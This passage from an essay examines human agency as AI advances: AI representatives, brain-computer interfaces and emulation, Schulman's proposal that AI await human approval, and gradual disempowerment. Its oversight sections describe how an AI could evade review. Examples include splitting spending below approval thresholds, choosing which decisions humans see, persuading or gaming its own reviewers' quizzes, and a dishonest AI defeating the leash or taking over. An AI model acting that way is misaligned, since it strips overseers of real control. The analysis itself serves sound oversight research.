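Suppose that overnight, Nadia's AI representative accepts earlier deliveries on her street in return for a lower rent and helps settle the town's budget. She is happy with both results. If the representative got them because she would have chosen them, she has what Sen calls effective freedom. Whether she took part in the decisions depends on what she contributed to them.

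A person might tell her AI representative that she wants longer library hours even if her taxes go up. She has then contributed to the budget decision, as a client contributes to her case by briefing her lawyer, and may have made a small difference to the budget. If the representative instead infers her preference from the books she borrows, she has done no more to shape the budget than drivers do to set their insurer's premiums. The budget and her satisfaction with it might be the same in both cases.

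In one of many intermediate cases, Nadia might glance at a summary each morning and press a button to approve it. CBS News reports that some researchers fear people will become thoughtless "approvers" of what their assistants do. If Nadia pressed the button without reading the summary, she would be in the position of Kokotajlo's child king.

Bargaining between representatives could also remove the chance that public decisions now give people to change each other's minds. At a town meeting, Nadia might hear a night nurse explain why the last bus matters to her, and decide against cutting it. Or she might persuade the nurse that the library matters more. Krier wants an agent to keep up with its user's changing values, but Nadia would have fewer occasions to change hers if her agent dealt with everyone for her. Her representative could tell her the nurse's reasons, or arrange for them to meet,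 instead of settling the matter overnight.

Nadia might therefore leave delivery times to her representative and go to the meeting about the bus herself. She would probably argue less well than the machine and might get a worse result, a risk she would have to accept to take part in the decision.

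## Merging with machines

A personal representative might argue brilliantly for Nadia at the town meeting, but Nadia herself would be no quicker or wiser than before. Some of the people building AI think she could be. They propose merging, so that people keep up with superintelligence by becoming part of it. There are three routes:

- In close teamwork, a person works constantly with an AI outside her body, through a phone, glasses or a screen.
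- A brain-computer interface connects her nervous system to a computer, usually through electrodes that a surgeon implants.
- In whole-brain emulation, a computer runs a copy of her brain in enough detail that the copy thinks as she does.

### The case for keeping up

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge suggested in 1993 that links between people and computers might become so intimate that we could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent. Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly in the hope of creating such links. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote him as saying that the company's long-term purpose is to make people "symbiotic with AI". He thinks the obstacle is that fingers are too slow, which limits bandwidth, the amount of information a person and a computer can exchange each second.

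In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman worries more about conflict. He argues that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so he would rather have everyone on one team. He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he thinks people may turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then has no further role.

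Altman also thought the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do and search engines determine what they think. He admitted he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms steered him toward. But this describes people losing their autonomy, and if it counts as merging, people can merge with machines without keeping up with them.

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a version of the argument that is more directly about agency. He doesn't want people to end up as pets. He would start with brain-computer interfaces that cut the time people and machines take to exchange information from seconds to milliseconds, then improve the brain biologically, and perhaps eventually upload minds to computers. If people took part in every step of a machine's thinking, he argued, they would have less reason to leave the high-level planning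 to it. CryptoSlate says he hopes people and AI will collaborate instead of competing. Dean Ball, the critic of the silent consensus, has similar hopes. In Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, he finds it hard to imagine people keeping a collective grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine".

These arguments assume that a closer connection to machines would let people keep up with them, and that the human part would still have something to contribute.

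### How far the technology has come

Close teamwork is already ordinary. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, programmers spend their days directing it and checking its work.

Implants are still experimental. On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, which gathers evidence for approval. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company has worked with more than 30 participants, but hasn't said how many will join the new trial or how long it will last. People with ALS, a disease that causes gradual paralysis, may be eligible.

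Neuralink's implant records activity in the part of the brain that controls the hands, and software turns it into cursor movements. According to the company figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), some participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a slower but carefully measured result from academic researchers in the BrainGate group, in which a participant typed 22 words a minute at home, with errors in 1.6% of words.

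We can compare these speeds with ordinary communication by converting them to bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister estimate that English carries only about one bit per character, because readers can guess much of what comes next, and they count five characters to a word.

| Way of communicating | Words a minute | Bits a second, roughly |
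|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing implant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing, fastest reported | 40 | 3.3 |
| Speech implant described by Zheng and Meister | 62 | 5 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's goal for its speech implant | 140 | 12 |
| Comfortable speed for a lecture | 160 | 13 |

The 140-word goal comes from Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Reaching it would transform the life of someone who can't speak, but it would only give her what most people already have.

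Neuralink also reports that a participant called Nick exceeded 10 bits a second with a cursor in his first week, while most people with a mouse manage 8 to 10. That figure isn't comparable with typing, because in tests of this kind the computer usually picks the target and the person only has to hit it. A high score is evidence of good aim but not much evidence of how fast anyone can think.

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, wants to avoid putting implants in brain tissue and plans to use molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. It raised $252 million from OpenAI and others in January 2026. According to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026), the company is thinking "in decades rather than years".

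Another company, Aleph, argues that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, which is enough to steer a cursor but not to follow thoughts that involve the whole brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents very detailed pictures of blood vessels that the company took through an intact skull. Blood flow reveals which parts of the brain are active, but it takes a second or more to respond, so this method seems unlikely to provide Buterin's millisecond exchanges.

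Emulating a human brain is further off. In 1986, biologists published a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of a small worm, and forty years later nobody can yet simulate everything the worm does. In 2024, an international team completed a diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, two million times as many.

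Zheng and Meister calculate that recording the strength of every connection in the brain would take about 50 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard drives. Reading the connections is much harder than storing them, because researchers have to slice up the brain and photograph it with electron microscopes. The resulting diagram also doesn't show exactly how strong each connection is, or how it changes when the brain learns something.

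### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister think Musk is wrong that slow fingers limit how fast people can communicate with computers. They collected measurements of how fast people perform many tasks, counting only differences that matter to the task. Pressing a different key counts, for example, but pressing the same key harder doesn't. Most of the results were close to 10 bits a second, though a person's eyes take in roughly a billion bits a second.

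If fingers were the bottleneck, people would be much faster at tasks that hardly use them. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to study the cube. Since the cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, he took in 65 bits at about 12 a second. He then spent only slightly longer on the moves. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would be fast enough.

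The exact number is less certain than the paper's title suggests. Its table includes 39 bits a second for speech, measured in another way, and up to 45 for reading. Angle puts the ceiling below 50 in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He has a stake in the question, since his company, Paradromics, makes implants. But even 50 bits a second would be very slow for a machine. Zimmer (2024) reports a different objection from the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, who thinks the rate would be far higher if it included the unconscious signals that keep us upright. That may be true, but people don't use those signals to make political decisions.

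Musk could reply, more promisingly, that the measurements all come from people using their natural bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans that nobody has yet measured. But he doubts that it is thousands of times faster, because the brain evolved to control a body and works at the body's pace.

Jiang separates the signals a device can record, the mental states a computer can decode from them, and what the person can choose, confirm and express. More electrodes improve the recording and the decoding. Paradromics claims its device can carry over 200 bits a second, about five times as much as speech, but a user would still have to decide what to say or whether to support a treaty. A faster channel could help people who can't move or speak, reduce errors and make using a computer less tiring.

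Devices that send information into the brain might do more. Jiang thinks nobody could simply upload the ability to play the piano, because the skill depends on how one person's brain, hands and hearing have adjusted to one another. He leaves open whether a device could write facts or concepts into the brain. If it could, a minister might understand a treaty in seconds, but the machine would probably choose which facts and arguments to write.

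Musk may also be wrong that a low rate would make people lose control. A president can stop a war with one bit, and at 10 bits a second anyone can pick one plan out of a thousand in a second. The hard part is knowing which plan to pick. The bandwidth argument therefore fails, because a faster channel wouldn't give people control and they needn't lose it with a slow one.

### Whether the human part still helps

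The year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a chess program. He hoped that people and machines would play better together than either did alone, and for a while they did. In 2005, two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs, including teams with grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a weak player who worked well with a machine could beat a strong computer. Many writers took this as a model for work in general.

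The partnership of person and program was the best chess player in the world for perhaps ten or fifteen years, until the programs improved. A player who overrules a modern program will usually make a worse move. In top-level correspondence chess, where players can consult programs for days before each move, almost every game is now a draw, so whatever the people add is rarely enough to win.

Chess might be unusual, because its rules are clear and the result is always known. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make results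 worse when the AI was better. Combinations did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions, though few of the experiments tested creation.

A person can improve on a better machine only by knowing when it is wrong. Suppose an AI diagnoses 90 out of 100 patients correctly. If a doctor corrects five of its ten mistakes but also overrules it in ten cases where it was right, together they diagnose 85 correctly.

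The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI was often poor by today's standards. But McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) found much the same pattern with a language model in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*. They asked doctors to list up to ten possible diagnoses for difficult published cases. Doctors working alone included the right diagnosis 34% of the time, doctors with the AI's help 52%, and the AI by itself 59%. The researchers worked at Google, which made the model, and the doctors had only written reports and could not examine the patients.

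The doctor lost those five cases because she couldn't tell which of the machine's answers to trust. Supporters of merging could say that these people were badly connected to their machines, and that an implant would make them a better team. An implant might save the doctor some typing, but she could send the machine the wrong correction through it just as easily.

A doctor might still contribute something besides accuracy. A patient may prefer six good months to twelve bad ones, and the doctor can't learn that from a diagnosis. People could therefore stay useful by supplying the aims, even if they added no skill. It is less clear whether they would still supply them after merging with machines.

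### The shrinking share

Teresa is a trade minister with an implant that connects her to an AI. In the first year, the AI makes nine decisions on her behalf for every one she makes herself. If the number it makes doubles each year and hers stays the same, after ten years she will make about one decision in 9,200.

She could insist on making more of them, as Buterin would like, but then the system would have to wait for her, and ministers in other countries who let their machines act without waiting would get better deals. So she has the same reason to keep extending the AI's role that Ball's company owners have to automate one more department, and the handover he fears in the economy would also happen within her own mind.

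This need not matter if she keeps the right decisions for herself. A chief executive makes a tiny share of her company's decisions and may still run it, because she sets its direction and can dismiss people who ignore her. Teresa could likewise choose the aims and leave everything else to the machine. But choosing aims well takes thought, and the machine would be better at working out what each aim would lead to. If it began to suggest aims as well, she would be in the same position as Ruth with her perfect adviser.

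In one respect, Teresa would be worse off than Ruth. When Ruth's adviser recommends something, Ruth knows that the idea came from outside and can argue with it or ask a friend. If an implant gave Teresa the same recommendation as a feeling that the treaty was wrong, she might mistake it for her own judgement. If the merger were close enough, she could not tell the machine's suggestions from her own thoughts, and so could not check what it was doing.

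Emulation could avoid part of this problem because it would speed up the whole person. If Teresa ran on a computer a thousand times faster than her brain, she could make a thousand times as many decisions without leaving any to a separate machine. It is the only one of the three routes that would remove the speed limit. But she would still think about one thing at a time, as people do, while a system designed from scratch could think about thousands. To compete with it, she would have to keep replacing the slower parts of her mind with something better.

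Merging would therefore keep people in charge only if something stopped this competition, and if people could stop it, they might not need to merge.

### Whether the merged being would still be you

All this assumes that the AI is separate from Teresa. If it had become part of her, its decisions would be hers, and her share would not have shrunk.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a mind can include things outside the skull. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything down in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers think the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up. They treat the notebook like memory because Otto always has it with him, can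 consult it easily, and trusts it without question. He had also accepted the address as correct when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that a belief requires this.

Teresa's implant would be at least as available and trusted as Otto's notebook. But the notebook holds only what Otto put there, whereas the AI would reach conclusions Teresa had never considered. If it decided overnight to oppose a fishing treaty, it would be strange to say that she had come to oppose the treaty while asleep. People do have sudden ideas, but these usually become settled views only after some thought. So the extended mind thesis gives more support for counting the AI's memory as hers, at least where it stores things she has accepted, than for counting its judgement as hers.

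Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people care too much about whether a future person will be *them*. He imagined a machine that scans a traveller, destroys his body and builds an exact replica on Mars. Parfit held that what matters is whether the replica has the traveller's memories, intentions and character, and that these links can be stronger or weaker. If he is right, Teresa has no reason to fear emulation as such.

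Teresa might still have a reason to fear a slow merger. Each year she could remember almost everything about the year before and keep nearly all of her aims, yet after fifty years she might have hardly any of the original ones left. Parfit distinguished this kind of unbroken chain from strong direct links between the person at the start and the person at the end. Ordinary people also change over fifty years, but the changes aren't usually made by a company.

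The philosopher Susan Schneider is more worried. In *Artificial You* (2019), she points out that a scanner might leave the original brain unharmed. Two people would then claim to be Teresa, and since they could live separate lives, they can't both be her. The natural conclusion is that the emulation is only a copy, so Teresa would have died if the scanner had destroyed her brain. Schneider also thinks we don't know whether computer chips can support consciousness. If they can't, a person who replaced her brain with chips piece by piece might gradually stop experiencing anything, while her body kept saying that she felt fine.

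Parfit has an answer to the first worry, because he thinks having a replica is about as good as surviving, but he has no comparable answer to the second. An emulation that felt nothing might still pursue Teresa's aims faithfully, as executors follow a will, but that would be a poor result for someone who had merged to keep taking part. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that humanity would disappear even in Altman's good outcome, and if Schneider's fears came true, there would be nobody left to enjoy that outcome.

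### Refusing, leaving and being overheard

UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* reports that Altman has said he wouldn't have anything implanted in his head, and that Neuralink hopes to start implanting healthy people by 2030. If that happened and the implants helped, other people might find them harder to refuse than Altman does.

Suppose that barristers with brain implants win more cases. No law requires the implants, but clients start to ask whether a barrister has one. Once every barrister has had the operation, nobody has an advantage, but all of them have taken the risk of brain surgery and none can safely go back. A ban could prevent this, but only if it also covered barristers and armies in other countries.

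The rich would probably get implants first. They could use the advantage to earn more and buy the next version sooner, so a short lead might become permanent. Governments could pay for everyone's implant, as Krier proposes they do for AI agents. That would help people who couldn't afford one, but not people who refused for religious or medical reasons. A society that valued the participation of people who refused would have to keep some jobs and public offices open to them.

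Giving up a merger with a machine might be harder than refusing one in the first place. A programmer can stop using an AI tomorrow, though she may have forgotten how to work without it. An implant needs a company to maintain it and a surgeon to remove it. Zheng and Meister describe blind patients who still have electronic implants in their eyes from companies that went out of business. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman, lost an implant she wanted to keep. The experimental device in her brain warned her of epileptic seizures, and she came to feel that she and it had become one. When the company ran out of money, she reluctantly had it removed, and she grieved for it. Someone who had reasoned with an implant for twenty years could lose much more than she did, and an emulation could not return to its original brain if that brain no longer existed.

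A device that helps someone speak might also reveal what they decided not to say. Jiang notes that a decoder may pick up words that a person is reading silently, has merely thought of or is trying to suppress. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University tested one safeguard. Their decoder of silent speech started working only when the user thought of the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98% of the time.

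A password protects her from accidents, but not from an employer who requires her to leave the decoder on or a company that changes the software. The recordings are also valuable to companies. Neuralink has collected more than 50,000 hours of them from its participants, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, and is using them to improve its decoders. In one experiment, it moved a model from one participant to another, left 99% of the model unchanged and still got better results than with the second person's existing decoder. New patients may therefore need less training, but a company might also be able to read someone's brain fairly well before it had learned much about her.

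Secrecy matters for participation as well as for comfort. An implant could weaken the secret ballot even more than a representative's voting record would, because a voter would carry it into the polling booth inside her skull. If the implant could also stimulate her brain, whoever controlled it would have nearly the power that Black had over Jones.

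## Requiring human approval

A president can stop a war by saying no, however slowly he thinks, but only if the machines wait for his answer. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has proposed building AI systems that always wait for a human's answer. In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, he starts from much the same worry as Ball, that companies will have strong economic reasons to let AI run them. He thinks the same might happen to armies and governments.

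### Schulman's leash

Schulman proposes what he calls a leash, which requires an AI to get a person's approval before any consequential action. The person has to understand why the AI proposes the action and what its benefits and drawbacks are. The AI might need to teach her the background first, and even quiz her to check that she has followed it. Somebody would have to define "consequential". Schulman's examples are transactions above a certain value and actions that seriously affect someone, such as firing them.

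If an AI managing a group of hospitals proposed closing a maternity ward, it would have to explain the decision to a manager called Omar, rather than just send him a message with an "Okay" button. The explanation would cover how many births a ward needs for its staff to stay in practice, how much further some women would have to travel, and where the savings would go. If Omar still couldn't say what would happen to a woman who went into labour twenty miles away, he wouldn't be ready to approve the closure.

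Schulman thinks engineers could start building a leash now, and that it would be challenging but feasible with current methods. An AI assistant should already ask before it spends its user's money or gives her password to another website, if only to protect her from fraud.

He also calls the idea "deeply flawed". Requiring approval slows things down, so there would be a lot of pressure to drop the requirement. He is more worried about regulators. New York's subway trains still have conductors, he says, because their union lobbied for them, and every other occupation could lobby for a rule that stops AI from doing its work. People would then lose many of the benefits of AI.

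A legislature can require human approval for closing a hospital ward without requiring a conductor on every train, though it would have to resist people who insist that their own work is consequential. The pressure to drop the approval requirement altogether looks like the bigger problem, because a legislature can't do much about a foreign competitor whose machines act without waiting for approval.

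Schulman admits that "leash" is slightly the wrong word, because the AI itself would enforce the limit by judging whether closing the ward was consequential and whether Omar had understood. The proposal could therefore stop an honest AI from gradually taking over decisions that people meant to keep, but it would give little protection against a dishonest one.

### Approving before and reviewing after

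*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which people exercise before or during an action, from oversight, which mostly means examining the action afterwards or setting policy. Omar exercises control when he decides whether the ward may close, while a panel that examines last year's closures exercises oversight. The panel can compensate people or recommend new rules, but a closed ward may be hard to reopen if its midwives have found other jobs.

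Reviewing actions afterwards doesn't make machines wait, and it is often good enough. If an AI wrongly refuses a customer a refund, the shop can pay her next week. So it makes sense to save prior approval for actions that people can't easily reverse.

Being asked first doesn't guarantee Omar any control. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person who only approves what a system has already worked out may add just a "veneer of human oversight" to an automated process. If Omar has thirty seconds, no alternatives to compare and nobody to question, he is in the position of the child king. He also needs to understand enough to notice when something has gone wrong. Instruments can help, as a speedometer shows a driver her speed more accurately than she could sense it. But Omar's main instrument would be an explanation written by the machine whose plan he is judging.

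A company might want to keep a human approver even if he never changes anything, because he may take the blame for a failure he had no real chance of preventing. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase for this role, "moral crumple zone", which compares the person to the front of a car that crumples to absorb the force of a crash.

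### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose a company runs 30,000 AI agents day and night, and each needs one ten-minute review an hour. The reviews take 5,000 hours of human attention every hour, so 5,000 people must be reviewing at all times. A week has 168 hours and a full-time reviewer works 40 of them, so the company needs 4.2 people for each position, or 21,000 in total, not counting cover for holidays.

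Ten minutes is also optimistic if the AI has to teach the reviewer something first. The table shows what happens if a review takes two hours, and if people review only one decision in a thousand.

| Decisions reviewed | Time for each review | Reviewers at work at any moment | Staff needed on 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 minutes | 5,000 | 21,000 |
| All | 2 hours | 60,000 | 252,000 |
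| One in 1,000 | 10 minutes | 5 | 21 |
| One in 1,000 | 2 hours | 60 | 252 |

Schulman's lessons and quizzes become practical if people review only one decision in a thousand. But people would then see only about 5,000 of the roughly five million decisions these agents make each week, which gives a great deal of power to whoever chooses the 5,000.

The company could randomly pick which decisions people review. If 1% of all decisions were bad, the weekly sample would contain about fifty bad ones, and people would soon notice a problem. A single disastrous decision that week would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in the sample.

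People could instead write a rule, such as reviewing every decision worth more than $10 million. A machine could then spend the same sum through a thousand decisions worth $10,000 each, perhaps without intending to avoid review. The maternity ward could close this way. The AI might leave a retiring midwife's post unfilled, move a clinic to another site and put off repairing the lift, and after two years little of the ward would be left.

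If the machine chose which decisions needed human approval, it would have what RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) calls agenda control, even though it would probably be the best judge of which decisions mattered most. A more promising addition is to let the people affected demand a review. Pregnant women and midwives would notice what was happening to the maternity ward, but people can't demand a review of a decision whose effects they can't see.

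Waiting for approval also slows the work. An agent that works a hundred times as fast as a person could do nearly 17 hours of human work during a ten-minute pause. According to the Straits Times column, AI can cut the time between finding a military target and striking it from hours to minutes or seconds. An army that stops to explain the background to a human approver may lose to one that doesn't, so human approval would be hardest to keep where mistakes are deadliest.

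Even the largest of these workforces, with 252,000 reviewers, would include only about one person in 200 in a country of fifty million. Everyone else would depend on how the reviewers got the job and whom they answered to.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong. Drivers have followed satnavs into rivers, for example. An experiment at Volvo suggests that people can make such mistakes even when they are paying attention.

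In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 drivers supervise highly reliable self-driving cars on a test track. After thirty minutes, the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag. The researchers had told some drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. Similarly, if Omar's employer checked only that he had opened every document, it would not learn whether he was relying on the machine to deal with any problems.

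People also defer to machines when they are solving problems. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments in which 1,372 participants answered reasoning questions where the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people working alone got about 46% right, while those with the chatbot got 71% right when it was correct and about 31% when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when they were mistaken.

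Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting the machine's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their results, but wrong advice still made them less accurate. People who trusted AI less, or who enjoyed thinking hard, were less prone to cognitive surrender.

Deferring to the chatbot was a reasonable way to answer these questions. People scored 25 points higher with it when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong, so on these figures it would raise a person's average score if it was right more than 37.5% of the time. But a reviewer's job is to catch the cases where the machine is wrong, and in those cases people did better without it.

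A reviewer who isn't sure should say so and delay the decision. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) finds that AI advice makes people less willing to say they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they earn money for accuracy.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep receiving requests stop looking closely at what they approve. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

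Better machines could make this worse. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is a serious mistake. A reviewer who handles six decisions an hour for 40 hours a week will see about one such mistake a year. To catch it, she would have to read every decision carefully, and she would probably stop doing that within a month or two.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise a machine get less practice at the work they judge. The most direct evidence comes from doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel using an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

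In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The fall is large enough to worry about, but the study was not randomized, so a change in which patients came to the clinics could explain some or all of it.

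A Norwegian trial didn't find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that chance could easily produce. The seven beginners did better while they had the AI, but the trial found no lasting gain or loss after they stopped using it. This is weak evidence about beginners, because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

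So it is uncertain whether a few months of using AI damages a doctor's skill. But all these doctors were still performing the examinations themselves, whereas many of the people who approve machines' plans would never make a plan of their own. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then to keep up their skills. Omar could perhaps do the same by running one small hospital without AI, if its patients accepted this.

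### When the machine makes the case

Under Schulman's proposal, the machine seeking approval also teaches the person who gives it, and it might be very good at persuading that person to approve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

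The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to AI came to support it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. These conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, not much longer than the reviews in the calculation above.

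AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to roughly the length and speed of a debater's messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People could hardly tell when the claims were false. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

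This is a problem for a proposal that depends on teaching. Limiting the AI to fifty words a message would make it less persuasive, but people also felt they learned less from the limited version. A quiz wouldn't solve the problem, because someone could pass it by remembering every point in a one-sided lesson.

The AI in these experiments was told to persuade, whereas engineers could tell a machine seeking approval to present the case against its plan as well. The participants were also members of the public, not specialists. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0.

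When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. For decisions that people can reverse, it would therefore be worth asking the reviewer again after six months, though by then the ward would already have closed.

### Making approval harder to give

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several changes that would strengthen Schulman's quiz. A reviewer could write down her own view before she sees the machine's recommendation, so that it doesn't become her starting point. At important moments, the system could ask her what would change her mind, or what assumption her approval rests on. She could take breaks, regularly do the underlying work without AI, and have no personal stake in approving proposals. Her employer could also plant known errors among the proposals. If she saw an error every week instead of once a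 year, she would have a reason to keep looking, and her employer would find out whether she still caught them.

These measures have drawbacks. People may dislike systems that make them think harder, and recording how long a reviewer spends on each case is workplace surveillance. Tired reviewers approve requests that sound confident and are easy to skim, so an AI trained on its approvals learns to produce more of them. Under Schulman's scheme, it might also learn to set quizzes that people pass, so someone other than the AI should probably write the questions.

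Cognitive surrender doesn't seem to be inevitable. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reports that some software engineering students took back their judgement from AI after their teachers relaxed deadlines and gave a lecture and a practical class on working with it. The students who kept their judgement relied partly on what they already knew about the technology. This evidence comes from students' own accounts and concerns code that a person could understand with some effort. Of these measures, relaxed deadlines would also be the hardest for a company in a race to offer.

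### How long people should keep the decision

As machines improve, requiring human approval will eventually make decisions worse on average. The AI Futures Project guesses that powerful people will keep requiring it long after that. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a possible "worst of both worlds" in which machines control their own data centres and could already take over, while people still delay solutions to urgent problems. Requiring approval would then do a lot of harm without protecting anyone from a takeover. The group accepts that such a period might still make sense if the machines' values differed from people's.

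*The last era of human mistakes* compares the situation to a chess game with thousands of lives at stake, in which it would be deeply irresponsible not to consult a computer, though we would probably keep some good players around to catch its errors. Forethought, a research organisation, publishes an argument for going further and handing decisions to AI systems that reflect carefully on moral questions, because they would be less likely than people to make terrible moral mistakes. The argument's reply to the objection that this would disenfranchise people is that the default course would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously. That might justify a handover if people knew they had such a machine, but they would first have to judge its moral reflection, which would be hard to do with a quiz like Omar's.

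Others, such as Amodei, would accept slower and worse decisions to keep self-government. But if a disease kills 200 people a day and a committee takes three weeks to understand a new vaccine, 4,200 people die in the meantime. Societies already accept delays like this when regulators test medicines, but mainly because an untested medicine might be dangerous. If the machine's vaccines had always been safe, the committee would have to tell the bereaved that it delayed the vaccine to preserve human self-government.

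People could avoid some of this delay by approving rules in advance. A city doesn't need to wake an official to open a floodgate if it has already decided that the gate should open whenever the river passes five metres. It could also decide in advance how much risk to accept from a vaccine during an epidemic. People would then have more time for decisions that no rule covers, such as whether to close the ward. Delaying that decision by a month usually does little harm.

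The two sides also have partly different purposes in mind. If approval is meant to catch the machine's mistakes, it should end when reviewers no longer catch any that matter, and planting errors for them to find would give some evidence of when that happens. But if approval is required because the hospital belongs to the people who use it, Omar's poor record at spotting mistakes is a reason to give him better advice or to ask the town instead.

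## Laws, votes and ownership as protection for human power

If the town votes to keep Omar's maternity ward, the vote matters only if whoever runs the hospitals obeys it. At present they mostly would, because ministers want to win the next election, midwives can strike, and taxpayers fund the hospitals. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what would happen to such pressures if machines did nearly all the work. They fear gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as the economy, the state and culture stop needing their participation. People might still have the vote, but it might no longer change much.

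### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think people keep large institutions working for them both by acting deliberately, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and by being needed. A state that lost the loyalty of its soldiers and tax collectors would soon fail, whatever its rulers intended. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed matters more, but it is hard to tell how much more, because every society so far has needed its people.

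In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labour. Cafés make coffee that people like because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. If machines did the work, wages would disappear, and businesses would have less reason to care what former workers wanted.

Governments came to educate people and give them rights partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A dictator also needs police, who may refuse to shoot at a crowd that includes their families. AI could replace taxpayers, officials and police, and could also detect a protest before it began.

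Culture has depended on people too, because ideas needed human minds to spread. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, have almost died out. Machines could keep spreading an idea however much it harmed the people who believed it.

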